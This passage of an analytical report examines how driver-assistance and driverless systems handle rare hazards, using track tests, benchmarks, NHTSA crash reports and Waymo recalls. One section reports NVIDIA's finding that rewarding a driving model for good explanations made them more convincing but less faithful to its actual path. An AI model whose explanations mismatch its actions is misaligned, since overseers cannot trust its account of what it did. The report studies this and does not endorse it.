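Road workers wear reflective strips on their arms and legs because human drivers quickly recognise the pattern of moving joints as a person. Kidd and Spivey (2024), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested whether the strips also help automatic braking. They drove three 2023 models at 25 mph towards an adult dummy crossing the road at night. The dummy wore black, black with reflective strips, a reflective jacket over black trousers, or white. They tested with light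 towers off and with the towers providing 10 lux or 20 lux at the crossing. Federal guidance recommends 20 lux.

IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average reduction in speed before the car reached the dummy. These are the low-beam results for two of the cars:

| Car and road lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
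|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

The CR-V hit the dummy in 84 per cent of all runs and the CX-5 in 88 per cent. Neither slowed at all when the dummy wore reflective strips. More light usually helped when the dummy wore black, but when it wore white, the CR-V did worse at 20 lux than at 10. The third car, a Subaru Forester, stopped in every run except one, when it slowed by more than 80 per cent.

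The Honda's and Mazda's results didn't improve steadily as the dummy became easier to see, which points to the software rather than just a lack of light. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the detection algorithms may be "too brittle", though they also say the sensors may be inadequate. A detector trained mostly on people in ordinary clothes may not recognize bright moving stripes as a person. This would be similar to Koopman's finding about people in bright yellow, described earlier. IIHS says the cause isn't clear, but the Forester shows that the problem can be solved in a production car.

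AAA used a different high-visibility outfit, a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material. Across its four cars, night-time avoidance rose slightly with this clothing, from 12 runs in 20 to 13. But the Accord detected the dummy in three of five runs when it wore ordinary clothing and in none when it wore the outfit. With only five runs for each, all three detections would fall in the ordinary-clothing runs about one time in twelve even if the clothing made no difference. The effect is more believable because Kidd and Spivey found the same thing in another Honda.

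The dummies in the standard IIHS pedestrian test wear black shirts and blue trousers. For 2026, IIHS requires a good pedestrian rating for its highest award, Top Safety Pick+, and 45 models had qualified by March (IIHS, 2026). *Four more models take home Top Safety Pick+ awards* (IIHS, 2026) reports that the 2026 Mazda CX-5 joined them in July. The CX-5 must therefore brake well for a dummy in those clothes, but the rating alone can't show whether it would now brake for a road worker.

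### Children and unusual poses

In IIHS's daytime test, a child dummy runs into the road from behind two parked vehicles. Euro NCAP, the European car-rating programme, has a similar test. In School Transportation News' *Latest Safety Tech on Vehicles Will Try to Avoid Hitting Pedestrians*, David Aylor of IIHS calls the child test the toughest. In AAA's 2019 tests, the cars hit a child dummy darting out from between parked cars in 89 per cent of runs at 20 mph and in every run at 30 mph.

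The parked cars probably matter more than the child's size or appearance, because they hide the dummy until it is close, and even a car with a perfect detector would need time to brake. IIHS doesn't run the child scenario at night because few child pedestrians die then. That is reasonable for a rating, but it means the test doesn't cover cases like Forest Grove, where two children were playing in the road after dark.

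The adult dummies in these tests all stand or walk upright. None lies in the road, crouches, carries a mattress or wears a costume, so the results are of little use for predicting how cars respond to people who do. A person lying down is harder to identify partly because they take up less of the car's vertical view. From 14.6 metres away, an upright adult 1.8 metres tall fills about 7 degrees of that view, or roughly 18 beams of a lidar with beams 0.4 degrees apart. Someone lying down and rising 0.3 metres above the road fills about 1.2 degrees, or three beams. That may be enough to detect an obstacle, but it provides very little information for identifying it.

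A costume or a large load changes a person's outline without making the person smaller. Lidar would still measure a solid object, so a car that brakes for anything solid should stop. A system that brakes only after labeling the object a person might not stop, or might keep changing the label, as in the Tempe collision described later. Testers could check this cheaply by repeating AAA's runs with a standard dummy on its side or in a bulky costume. They would need many more than five runs for each setup, because the Malibu's results varied so much even when nothing changed between runs.

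### The US rule on pedestrian braking

In May 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which requires automatic emergency braking in new cars and light trucks. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, vehicles must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness and brake for them at speeds up to 45 mph. At 45 mph, a car with the assumed delay and deceleration needs 39 metres to stop, much farther than any stopping distance in AAA's 25 mph tests.

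The automatic emergency braking rule includes a test in which a pedestrian crosses from behind an obstruction. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) amended the rule that November, correcting an error in this scenario but leaving most of the rule unchanged.

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031, as CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports. The extension is still only a proposal, although Land Line's *NHTSA* describes it as already decided. The agency cited its preliminary tests of 2025 models, in which systems performed poorly at high speed and in low light. Safety advocates call the delay unnecessary.

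The carmakers' trade group sued in January 2025 to block the rule, arguing that available technology can hardly meet it, and the case is still pending. *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a Reuters report carried by Boursorama, says the group objects in particular to the requirement to avoid a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph, which doesn't concern pedestrians. The Camry and Forester results suggest that braking for a pedestrian in the dark is already practical at 25 mph, but they don't show whether it is at 45 mph. NHTSA had estimated that the whole rule would save at least 360 lives a year.

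NHTSA (2025) also postponed adding pedestrian braking to its consumer ratings, the New Car Assessment Program, from the 2026 to the 2027 model year.

### What carries over to driverless cars

Emergency braking is a backup for a human driver, so its designers have reason to delay it until a collision is nearly certain. In the night runs with the dummy in ordinary clothing, the Tesla warned its driver at a distance of about 25 metres and began emergency braking at about 3 metres. A driverless car has no driver to wait for and can slow gently from much farther away. The collision rates in these tests therefore can't be used to estimate those of robotaxis, including Tesla's, which run different software.

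The effect of darkness applies less to cars with lidar than to cars that rely on cameras. The clothing results are harder to apply to lidar. Reflective strips return a strong laser pulse, which should make a person easier to detect, but the system must still identify what the bright points belong to. Parked vehicles block lidar just as they block cameras, so the timing calculation applies to every car.

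*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes structured tests, along with simulations of thousands of scenarios in which the car must brake or steer immediately. Waymo compares the car's results with those of a simulated human driver whose reactions and braking are based on records of real driving.

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) calls this reference driver NIEON, for a non-impaired driver with eyes always on the conflict. This standard is demanding because many real drivers are tired, drunk or looking at a phone. The model's response time depends on how quickly the danger becomes apparent. Waymo then compares how often each driver collides and how often the collision would cause injury.

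Suppose the attentive human takes one second to respond and Waymo's car takes half a second (both figures are invented). If a person appears 10 metres ahead, both hit them, the car at 18 mph and the human at 25 mph, so the car avoids no more collisions than the human but may cause less severe injuries. At 15 metres, the car stops and the human hits the person at 19 mph. At 20 metres, the car stops again and the human hits the person at 3 mph, so the car avoids a collision but prevents very little injury. The comparison therefore depends a good deal on which distances the scenarios include.

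Waymo chooses those scenarios and sets the response time that determines how strict the standard is. The tests cover only the car's response to conflicts that someone else starts, so it gets little credit for having slowed down earlier. Simulated tests of a person in a costume also depend on how realistic the sensor data is. If the simulated person is too easy to recognise, the result leaves out the half second lost when the software is unsure how to label the person.

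## Tests of models that explain unusual road scenes in words

When a detector can't classify an object, the rest of the image may still contain clues. A rake against a fence and a toy on the pavement make it more likely that children are near a leaf pile, and a traffic cone beside a dark circle suggests an open manhole. Developers hope vision-language models, which are trained on far more than driving data, can use such clues.

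At 30 metres, a cone 0.7 metres tall beside an open manhole fills about 1.3 degrees of the camera's view from top to bottom, roughly 19 times as much as the hole. A model could therefore respond to the cone long before the hole is clearly visible. But the cone is there only if somebody has already found the hole. If a thief has just taken the cover, the model has to rely on the few rows of pixels that show the hole, like any other camera system.

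### Three ways to connect the model to a car

Developers can use the large model outside the car, to label recorded drives or train a smaller model. NVIDIA first presented its Alpamayo family of driving models as "teachers" for the software in the vehicle, according to IT-Online's *Nvidia's Alpamayo family accelerates reasoning-based autonomous vehicle development* (2026). Using the large model offline adds no delay on the road. Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues note in *A Systematic Review of Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) that offline analysis can also be more thorough than analysis during a drive. But offline analysis can't help a car with the leaf pile in front of it unless the smaller model has learned from that analysis.

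A second arrangement, as in Waymo's hybrid system, uses a slow model to advise a fast controller. The controller still reacts quickly, and the advice arrives later. Suppose the advice takes two seconds (an invented figure) and the hazard is 40 metres ahead. At 14 metres per second, the car has 12 metres left when the advice arrives and needs about 23 to stop. If the controller brakes gently during those two seconds, at 2.5 metres per second squared, the car has 17 metres left and needs only about 11. The advice is therefore much more useful if the controller slows down for anything doubtful while waiting for it.

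In the third arrangement, one model writes its reasoning and then outputs a path. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports that 40 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning take 70 milliseconds on a powerful graphics card. At that rate, a 400-token explanation would take 0.7 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h would travel nearly 10 metres.

| Model | Delay from images to path | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
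| Path only | 29 ms | 0.4 m |
| Alpamayo-R1, 40 tokens of reasoning | 99 ms | 1.4 m |
| The same, with the path also written as tokens | 312 ms | 4.4 m |
| Alpamayo 2 Edge, on an in-car computer | 160–190 ms | 2.2–2.7 m |

The last row comes from NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026), where the figure appears in an AI-generated summary. Alpamayo 2 Edge has 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and generates reasoning only when needed. This saves computing time on routine roads, but something in the scene has to trigger the reasoning. If the model mistakes an open manhole for ordinary dark asphalt, it will probably drive on without generating any.

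### COOOL and CODA-LM

*COOOL* (AlShami, Kalita and colleagues, 2024) collects 200 dashcam videos with hazards such as kangaroos, wild boars, plastic bags and smoke. For each video, a system must identify when the driver started to react, which object was the hazard and what it was. The final score is the average accuracy on these three tasks. To discourage guessing, the second and third tasks divide the number of correct answers by the number of real hazards or the number of guesses, whichever is larger. If a kangaroo is the only hazard and a system marks it along with three other objects, the system scores 25 per cent on the second task.

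The benchmark gives every system a box around each candidate object, so it tests judgement more than detection. There are most often three candidates when the driver reacts, and a random pick from three would be right about a third of the time if one of them is the hazard. The naming task is also lenient, because a description counts as correct if it contains the right category name. AlShami and colleagues supply a simple baseline that picks the box nearest the centre of the image, but don't report its score. *Zero-shot Hazard Identification in Autonomous Driving* (2024) tries another method on the same videos and notes that their quality varies.

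CODA-LM uses still images and requires longer answers. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) annotated 9,768 street scenes and kept 500 for the final test (*Automated Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models on Self-driving Corner Cases*). A model has to describe everything in the scene that affects driving, explain an object inside a red box, and give driving advice. GPT-4 grades each answer against a reference text, and people check the grades. The table gives some of the scores, which are out of 100.

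| Model | Whole scene | Boxed object | Driving advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA1.5-7B | 19.3 | 42.1 | 23.2 |
| Gemini-Pro | 25.2 | 51.4 | 27.4 |
| GPT-4V | 57.5 | 56.3 | 63.3 |
| CODA-VLM | 55.0 | 77.7 | 58.1 |

These models are now well out of date. Three of the four scored much higher when the red box marked the object. The grading differs between tasks, so the columns aren't strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that finding the unusual object was harder than explaining it. CODA-VLM, which Chen and colleagues trained on their own scenes, improved most on the boxed objects.

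GPT-4V had an advantage in this test because it wrote the first drafts of the reference texts, which people then revised. The grading also penalises any object that isn't in the reference, to discourage models from inventing objects. If GPT-4V and the reviser both overlooked an open manhole, a model that correctly mentioned it would lose points. This could happen because GPT-4V tended to miss inconspicuous obstacles, as Chen and colleagues found. They reduced the problem by making GPT-4V go through the scene one category at a time.

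### Waymo's long-tail dataset

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests the path a model plans instead of its description of the scene. The dataset has 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each, including 1,505 for the final test. In a sample of 6.4 million miles of driving, search software and human reviewers together kept about 0.03 per cent as rare enough for the dataset.

For each scene in the test, human raters choose three possible paths and score them from 0 to 10. A model's path gets the full score of a rated path if it stays close enough to it, and less if it doesn't:

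score = s × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0)

Here s is the raters' score and d is the model's distance from the rated path divided by the permitted distance. At 50 km/h, the model's path may be up to 1 metre to either side of the rated path, or 4 metres ahead or behind, after three seconds. If the best path scores 10 and the model is 1.2 metres to the side of it, d is 1.2 and the score falls to 6.3. The software takes the best result from the three rated paths, averages the checks at three and five seconds, and raises any score below 4 to 4.

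| Method | Written reasoning | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Poutine | Yes | 7.99 |
| UniPlan | No | 7.78 |
| HMVLM | Yes | 7.74 |
| DiffusionLTF | No | 7.72 |
| AutoVLA | Yes | 7.56 |
| Swin-Trajectory | No | 7.54 |

The models that reason in words took first, third and fifth place, so reasoning alone doesn't guarantee a better path. Poutine's lead is also hard to attribute to reasoning, because its developers used the raters' score as the reward in training, while AutoVLA's developers rewarded closeness to the recorded path. Xu and colleagues consider this difference the main reason Poutine gained more from that stage of training.

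The scoring is too tolerant for a missing manhole cover. Suppose the raters give 10 to a path that moves 0.9 metres to the left so that the wheels clear the hole. A path that stays in the middle of the lane and puts a wheel in the hole three seconds later also gets 10, because it is within the permitted metre. The score would penalise driving into the hole only if the best response were to stop, because a car that drove on would soon be far more than 4 metres ahead of the stopping path.

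### NVIDIA's Alpamayo tests

*Alpamayo-R1* most directly compares driving with and without written reasoning. NVIDIA trained versions of the same model on the same scenes and measured how far their planned paths were from the one the human driver took. Each version proposed six paths, each covering about six seconds of driving, and NVIDIA scored only the closest. On difficult scenes, the average error was 99 cm for the version that output only a path and 87 cm for the one that wrote out its reasoning first. A third version, which named its manoeuvres without explaining them, had an error of 93 cm, so about half of the improvement came from naming the manoeuvre.

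NVIDIA then let the model drive in 75 simulated scenes rebuilt from recorded drives. With reasoning, the share of scenes in which the car left the road fell from 17 to 11 per cent, and the error margins of 3 and 2 points don't overlap. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4 to 3 per cent, which NVIDIA reports as a 25 per cent reduction, but the difference is less than one scene in 75 and the margins overlap widely. The distance driven between incidents that were the car's fault rose only from 0.86 to 0.87 km.

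*Alpamayo-R1* defends the small number of scenes by saying that NVIDIA picked the most demanding ones. NVIDIA has since tested Alpamayo 2 Super, a model with 34 billion parameters, in a larger set of 913 scenes. TMTPost's *英伟达发布Alpamayo 2 Super自动驾驶模型，开放商业授权助推Robotaxi规模化部署* reports that the model came out on 4 August 2026. NVIDIA gives it a score of 1.50 ± 0.13, compared with 1.37 ± 0.10 for a smaller predecessor. These ranges overlap too. If the score still means kilometres between incidents, as it did for Alpamayo-R1, the larger model left the road or came too close to someone about every 1.5 km. The scenes are much harder than ordinary driving, so this isn't a rate to expect on the road.

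Using more scenes gives a more precise average, but the set may still include very few examples of any one rare hazard. Scenes rebuilt from recordings also leave out anything the recording cars never encountered.

### Invented objects and mismatched explanations

A driving model can write a sensible explanation and then do something else. In one example from *Alpamayo-R1*, the text described the car stopping at a stop sign and then accelerating, but the planned path stopped halfway and never resumed. NVIDIA's software measures this by comparing the manoeuvre in the text with the one in the path. It counts a mismatch if they differ or if it can't interpret the text. The table shows how the results changed as NVIDIA added rewards during training.

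| Training | Explanation score (0–5) | Text matches path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 62% | 6.9% |
| Reward for good explanations | 4.5 | 53% | 5.8% |
| Also a reward for matching | 4.5 | 85% | 6.2% |
| Also a penalty for unsafe paths | 4.4 | 83% | 3.7% |

Rewarding the model only for good explanations made its text more convincing but less closely tied to its driving. NVIDIA therefore also rewarded it when the two matched, which clearly helped, although 17 per cent of cases still failed the matching check in the final version. Penalising unsafe paths reduced close encounters the most, while the explanation score fell slightly, so a good explanation is weak evidence of a safe path.

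The check also covers only what the car does, not why. A model could write that the car is slowing for a cyclist when it is actually slowing for a red light, and the software would count this as a match.

It is harder to measure how often a model invents objects. *Alpamayo-R1* acknowledges that a model trained only by imitation may give causes that aren't in the scene. It can also leave out real ones. At a construction site, the model described ordinary traffic behind a red car and didn't mention the barriers. The explanation score combines both kinds of error with wrong manoeuvres, so it can't isolate invented causes.

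During training, NVIDIA uses a second model to grade the explanations, arguing that models are better at checking this kind of reasoning than at producing it. One test gives this some support. GPT-5 checked training labels through a series of true-or-false questions, and its answers matched those of human reviewers 92 per cent of the time. But those labels were for recorded scenes, and the grader in training compares the model's text with a reference, so it may miss whatever the reference leaves out.

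Alpamayo 2 Super can also draw a box round each object it mentions. On NVIDIA's own test questions, its boxes overlapped the correct ones by 71 per cent on average, compared with 17 per cent for Qwen3-VL 32B, a general-purpose model. Other software could then check whether lidar detects anything solid at the box's location. This should reveal when a reported pedestrian isn't there, but it can't confirm that a child is under a pile of leaves or that a manhole is open.

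General-purpose models may still reason better about unusual scenes than models built for driving. On a benchmark of driving explanations, NVIDIA reports a score of 0.433 for Alpamayo 2 Super and 0.502 for GPT-5.5. All the Alpamayo results come from NVIDIA, its developer.

### Holes and debris that a car can drive over

The published descriptions of COOOL, CODA-LM, WOD-E2E and the Alpamayo tests don't list open manholes or missing covers among their hazards. The closest match is in WOD-E2E, which includes flooded and severely degraded roads but puts them in the same category as animals and furniture. COOOL includes plastic bags and smoke, which a car can usually drive through. *2COOOL* (2025), which introduces a workshop based on the benchmark, says the labels also record how the human driver responded, but none of the three scored tasks tests whether a model can judge if driving through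 would have been safe.

Even if the tests included holes, the small images would make them hard to detect. *Alpamayo-R1* gives 448 by 280 pixels as an example input size, and its narrower front camera covers 30 degrees. At that resolution, a manhole 30 metres away is about 17 pixels wide and one pixel high, and at 22 metres it is about two pixels high. The baseline model in WOD-E2E combines all eight camera images into one picture of 768 by 768 pixels, which leaves even less detail.

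Larger images would help, but doubling the resolution in both directions quadruples the number of image tokens the model has to process. Developers are trying to use fewer tokens. In one of NVIDIA's experiments, compressing each image from 160 tokens to 8 slightly reduced the average path error. That is useful for ordinary driving, but an average over ordinary roads would hardly change even if the compression removed every open manhole from the image.

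## Crash reports, recalls and restrictions from driverless fleets

Benchmarks and track tests leave out most of the potholes, debris and damaged road surfaces that driverless cars drive over on public roads. In the United States, the companies that run these cars must report certain crashes to NHTSA and file a recall when they find a safety defect, even if the repair is only a software update.

### Who has to report a crash

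NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, requires only the manufacturers, developers and operators it names to report crashes. It covers automated driving systems and Level 2 driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed but need a human to watch the road throughout. A company has to report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency uses the reports to look for defects. Companies don't have to supply their mileage or the number of cars they run, so the reports alone can't give a crash rate.

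Companies must report a crash within five days if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, or a vehicle strikes a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if any vehicle needs towing. Reports of less serious crashes involving these systems are due by the middle of the following month.

Each report combines fixed fields, such as speed and weather, with a short narrative written by the company. The company can ask NHTSA to keep the narrative, the software version and whether the car was inside its operating domain confidential. Waymo's narratives are mostly public, with the day and the street names removed. They usually describe where the car was going and what it touched, but rarely what its sensors detected.

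### What changed in June 2025

Before June 2025, companies had to report even trivial damage to or caused by a car that was driving itself. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) added a $1,000 damage threshold for the milder crashes. A company must still report damage below that amount if its car was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or an object.

A company therefore still has to report a driverless car that damages itself in a hole, however small the repair bill. But if the car brakes for a harmless shadow and the car behind bumps it, causing $800 of damage and no injuries, the company no longer has to report the crash. As a result, the amendment removes some evidence of false alarms but keeps most of the evidence of missed hazards.

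The crash reports leave out many errors of both kinds because the order defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A car that straddles an open manhole, drives through a leaf pile unharmed or stops for one needlessly has not crashed under that definition.

The change also makes years harder to compare, because the number of reports can fall even if the driving does not improve. Waymo (2025) published notes on how it fitted the amended reports into its own safety statistics.

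### Potholes, missing pavement and manhole covers

The form has no category for a hole, so reports of Waymo cars driving into potholes or missing pavement list the crash partner as "Other, see Narrative". Anyone looking for such cases has to search the narratives. Platform Aeronaut's *SGO Crash Reports*, on a website that tracks robotaxi fleets, reproduces 2,686 reports that match vehicles on its lists. At least seven of these reports concern the road surface or a utility cover.

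| Date and place | Speed | What the car drove over |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023, Phoenix | 8 mph | Removed section of road |
| January 2025, Paradise, Nevada | 4 mph | Dislodged manhole cover |
| August 2025, Phoenix | 13 mph | Removed section of pavement |
| November 2025, Dallas | 9 mph | Pothole |
| January 2026, Los Angeles | 10 mph | Raised pavement around a utility cover |
| April 2026, Los Angeles | 10 mph | Raised pavement around a utility cover |
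| May 2026, Dallas | 7 mph | Pothole at a car park entrance |

The count of seven is a minimum, because the website leaves out reports that don't match its vehicle lists and companies use different words for the same hazard. Two of the seven narratives mention a pothole, two mention a removed section of road and one mentions a manhole cover.

None of the crash reports describes an automated system driving into an open manhole. The nearest is Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30610-9722* (2025), about a test car run by Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. The car was driving itself until its operator took over and drove onto a loose manhole cover. The cover tipped up and struck the rear wheel, breaking the rim, and the car turned and hit a concrete planter. The report is in the file only because of the 30-second rule. It shows that a displaced cover can disable a car at walking pace and that a trained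 human can misjudge one. Because the operator was driving, it can't show what Zoox's software would have done.

The two Phoenix cases are more informative because nobody was at the wheel. In Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-6548* (2023), a Waymo car entered a lane under construction and a front wheel dropped off the paved surface. Nearly two years later, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-11500* (2025), another changed lanes for a parked truck with a flashing arrow and followed a line of orange pylons through a construction zone, but still put a wheel over a section where workers had removed the pavement.

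Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-13093* (2025) describes a Waymo car whose left wheels entered a Dallas pothole and whose underside hit the road. A test driver was aboard, and the narrative doesn't mention the driver trying to take over. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-14942* describes a similar contact six months later, when a Waymo car turned into a car park.

The Los Angeles reports concern the opposite shape, a bump. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-13583* (2026) and *Report 30270-14580* (2026) describe almost identical accidents, three months apart, involving different cars. In each, a car with no one in the driver's seat was heading southwest in an alley when it scraped its underside at a utility cover with raised pavement around it. The street names are removed, so readers can't tell whether the second car repeated the first car's accident in the same alley.

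As calculated earlier, a manhole is hard to detect from the stopping distance at 30 mph, but the fastest speed in the table is 13 mph. At that speed, a car with the same half-second delay and braking at 6 metres per second squared needs only about 5.7 metres to stop. From there, a 0.6-metre opening fills more than 1.6 degrees of a roof sensor's view, enough for about four lidar beams spaced 0.4 degrees apart. Unless the cars had been going much faster and had already braked, their sensors probably recorded something unusual in time for them to stop. The software may have treated the opening as ordinary road, or measured it correctly and judged it shallow enough to cross. The narratives don't show which happened, and the two faults would need different repairs.

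### Debris and fallen objects

At least ten Waymo reports between February 2024 and April 2026 mention debris. Six come from the Phoenix area and one each from San Francisco, Austin, Atlanta and San Mateo. The speeds range from 10 to 63 mph, and most are well above those in the table of holes.

Some of the debris in Platform Aeronaut's reports gave the car little time to react. In *Report 30270-14629*, a piece flew over a freeway median and landed in the lane of a Waymo car doing 63 mph. In *Report 30270-11146*, the vehicle ahead hit a stationary piece and sent it across the road. In *Report 30270-13447* (2025), a hand truck fell from a heavy truck in Brisbane, California, and the Waymo car behind ran over the hand truck at 7 mph. The heavy truck's trailer door was open, so a cautious human driver might have kept well back.

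A Waymo car in Phoenix was travelling at 26 mph when it struck a stationary white object in the middle of its lane, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-7312*. The report gives the object's height only as less than 12 inches. At 17 metres, the distance the car needed to stop, an object 30 cm (12 inches) high fills about 1 degree of the view, but one 5 cm high fills less than 0.2 degrees. Without a more exact height, we can't tell whether the system should have detected the object in time. The system may also have detected it and decided to drive over it.

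Two reports from Avride, another robotaxi developer, allow a slightly better comparison. Both concern traffic signs lying in the right lane in Dallas in March 2026. In Platform Aeronaut's *Report 31101-14650*, the car drove straight into the sign at 23 mph. In Platform Aeronaut's *Report 31101-14647*, the car moved towards the left lane after "noticing" the sign, but clipped it with its right front corner at 29 mph. The word "noticing" shows that the second car detected the sign but reacted too late or too little. The first report doesn't establish whether the car failed to detect the sign or misjudged it.

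Leaf piles don't appear in any of these reports. That is only weak evidence that cars handle leaves well, because driving through leaves normally does no damage and so produces no report.

NHTSA can ask a company for details that a crash report's narrative leaves out. In 2026 it opened a preliminary investigation of Avride, citing a list of crash reports. It says it will assess the technical causes and the safeguards already in place.

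### The utility pole that Waymo's software undervalued

Recall filings describe the fault as well as the accident. The company writes them, and NHTSA publishes them.

On 21 May 2024, a Waymo car with no passengers was pulling over in a Phoenix alley when it hit a wooden utility pole. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-7794* gives the speed as 8 mph and the time as shortly before noon. Waymo recalled 672 cars, its whole fleet, according to WTOP's *Waymo recalls more than 600 self-driving vehicles for software map updates* (2024).

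Waymo identified two faults, according to The Robot Report. The map had no hard edge between the pole and the drivable part of the alley, and the software gave the pole too low a "damage score", an estimate of how much harm a collision with it would do. No outsider has confirmed this account.

If the account is right, the car detected the pole, because software can only score an object it has registered. In terms of the earlier comparison, Waymo's error was in estimating the harm from a collision, and even a perfect detector would not have corrected it. A low score would suit a plastic bag or loose leaves, but not a solid pole.

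*The Waymo utility pole crash* (2024) suggests that the car could probably have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble. It failed because it was pulling over and a pole stood where the map showed a safe place to stop. The post also raises the question of how a low score for utility poles got through peer review, simulation and road testing. Poles are among the most common objects on a street, so if testing missed this error, it could easily miss a similar one for something rare.

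Waymo introduced new driverless software on 29 May and a new map on 4 June, eight and fourteen days after the collision, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024). A fleet operator can correct a known fault in every car far faster than anyone could retrain human drivers.

### Gates, floods and closed ramps

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 Waymo vehicles whose software could let them hit gates, chains and similar barriers. A chain is solid but thin. At 20 metres, one 2 cm thick spans about 0.06 degrees vertically, less than half the angle of an open manhole at about the same distance. But it hangs above the road and stretches across the whole lane, so a sensor has many chances to detect part of it.

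The defect affected software older than the release of 7 November 2024, but Waymo filed the recall on 12 May 2025. Waymo had therefore replaced the faulty software about six months before the filing, so the date of a recall doesn't reliably show when the cars had the fault.

NHTSA had already opened an inquiry into Waymo in May 2024, based on 22 incidents, 17 of them crashes. According to NHTSA, the incidents included possible traffic violations and collisions in which the Waymo car was the only vehicle being driven. By the end, the agency had counted 109 crash reports. *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators* reports that the agency closed the case without further action after two recalls.

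The flood recall of May 2026 comes closest to the problem of the leaf pile, because in both cases the sensors record only the surface. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says that on faster roads a Waymo car might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that it might be unable to cross. The car could then enter the water and lose control.

Waymo's first remedy was to tighten the weather limits on its service and update its maps. NHTSA (2026) says every affected car had these changes by 20 April, while the permanent repair was still in development. Limiting where the cars drive and in what weather is a sensible response to floods, because forecasts give some warning of heavy rain and low-lying roads flood repeatedly.

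The fourth recall concerns freeway construction zones. On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign into a construction zone, and cars did the same five times on 19 April. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says the cars did not recognise the signs. The closures were planned, so an up-to-date map could have kept the cars off the ramps even if their cameras misread every sign. It would also have kept them away from any trenches, which a car that enters a construction zone by mistake may have to detect at freeway speed.

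All four recalls came after someone had identified a fault. A weakness doesn't lead to a recall filing if it hasn't yet caused a visible accident, or if the accidents it causes look unrelated.

### Records of needless stops

There is even less evidence of false alarms. Stern's *Angry Residents, Abrupt Stops* describes Arizona police reports in which a driverless Waymo car stopped unexpectedly in the middle of a road and a collision followed. Waymo called such malfunctions rare. In another case, a police officer blamed a Waymo car's sudden stop for a rear-end collision, but the officer received the citation. Traffic law generally requires the driver behind to leave enough room, so a finding of fault is weak evidence of whether the stop was necessary.

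In *Collision Patterns and Reporting Blind Spots*, Alam, Zhang and colleagues (2026) classified 970 crash reports from California. The largest group was 266 rear-end collisions involving a stopped automated car. Some of those cars may have stopped for a shadow or a bush, but others must have been waiting at a red light, and the reports often lack the detail to tell which. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reports scored 0.97 for recording the general situation but only 0.48 for the finer details of what the road users did.

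California's disengagement reports record occasions during testing when the software or the test driver ends automated driving. They omit cases where a car brakes for a bush, waits and continues by itself. They also include cases where the driver takes over as a precaution, even if the software would have coped. A fall in disengagements can therefore result from better software, drivers who are less quick to take over, or easier routes.

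### What injury-crash rates measure

Waymo publishes its mileage, so people can calculate its crashes per mile. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (2023), a study by Waymo's own researchers, covered 7.14 million miles without a human driver and found a lower rate of injury crashes than for human drivers. Waymo has since moved to a public data hub, where outsiders can download and check its crash counts, mileage and human benchmarks.

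Dividing crashes by miles isn't enough to compare driverless cars with human drivers, because companies have had to report very small crashes, while human drivers don't report every scrape to the police. IIHS says California's form covers damage of any amount, so it includes many incidents below the typical $1,000 threshold for human drivers. In a letter to NHTSA, IIHS (2026) says it excluded 25 per cent of the federal records from its analysis and that 78 per cent of the rest were milder than crashes in police records. By that count, only about one record in six is comparable with an ordinary police-reported crash, so using the raw total would make driverless cars look much worse than they are.

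NHTSA's analysts are also cautious. Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, sorts 1,493 crashes by what the vehicles were doing. Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation*, says explicitly that she makes no safety claims based on her statistics.

Even a perfectly accurate injury rate would be nearly useless for judging how a fleet handles rare hazards. Suppose a fleet has one injury crash per million miles (an invented figure), or 270 in 270 million miles. One more injury crash, caused by driving into an open manhole, would raise the total by only 0.4 per cent. A fleet could fail at every open manhole it encountered and still have a far better record than human drivers. But a weakness with such a small effect on the total may also be a poor reason to keep a safer fleet off the road.

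### Why fleet records can't give a miss rate

The number of reports depends on three things that the public records don't separate:

R = N · m · c

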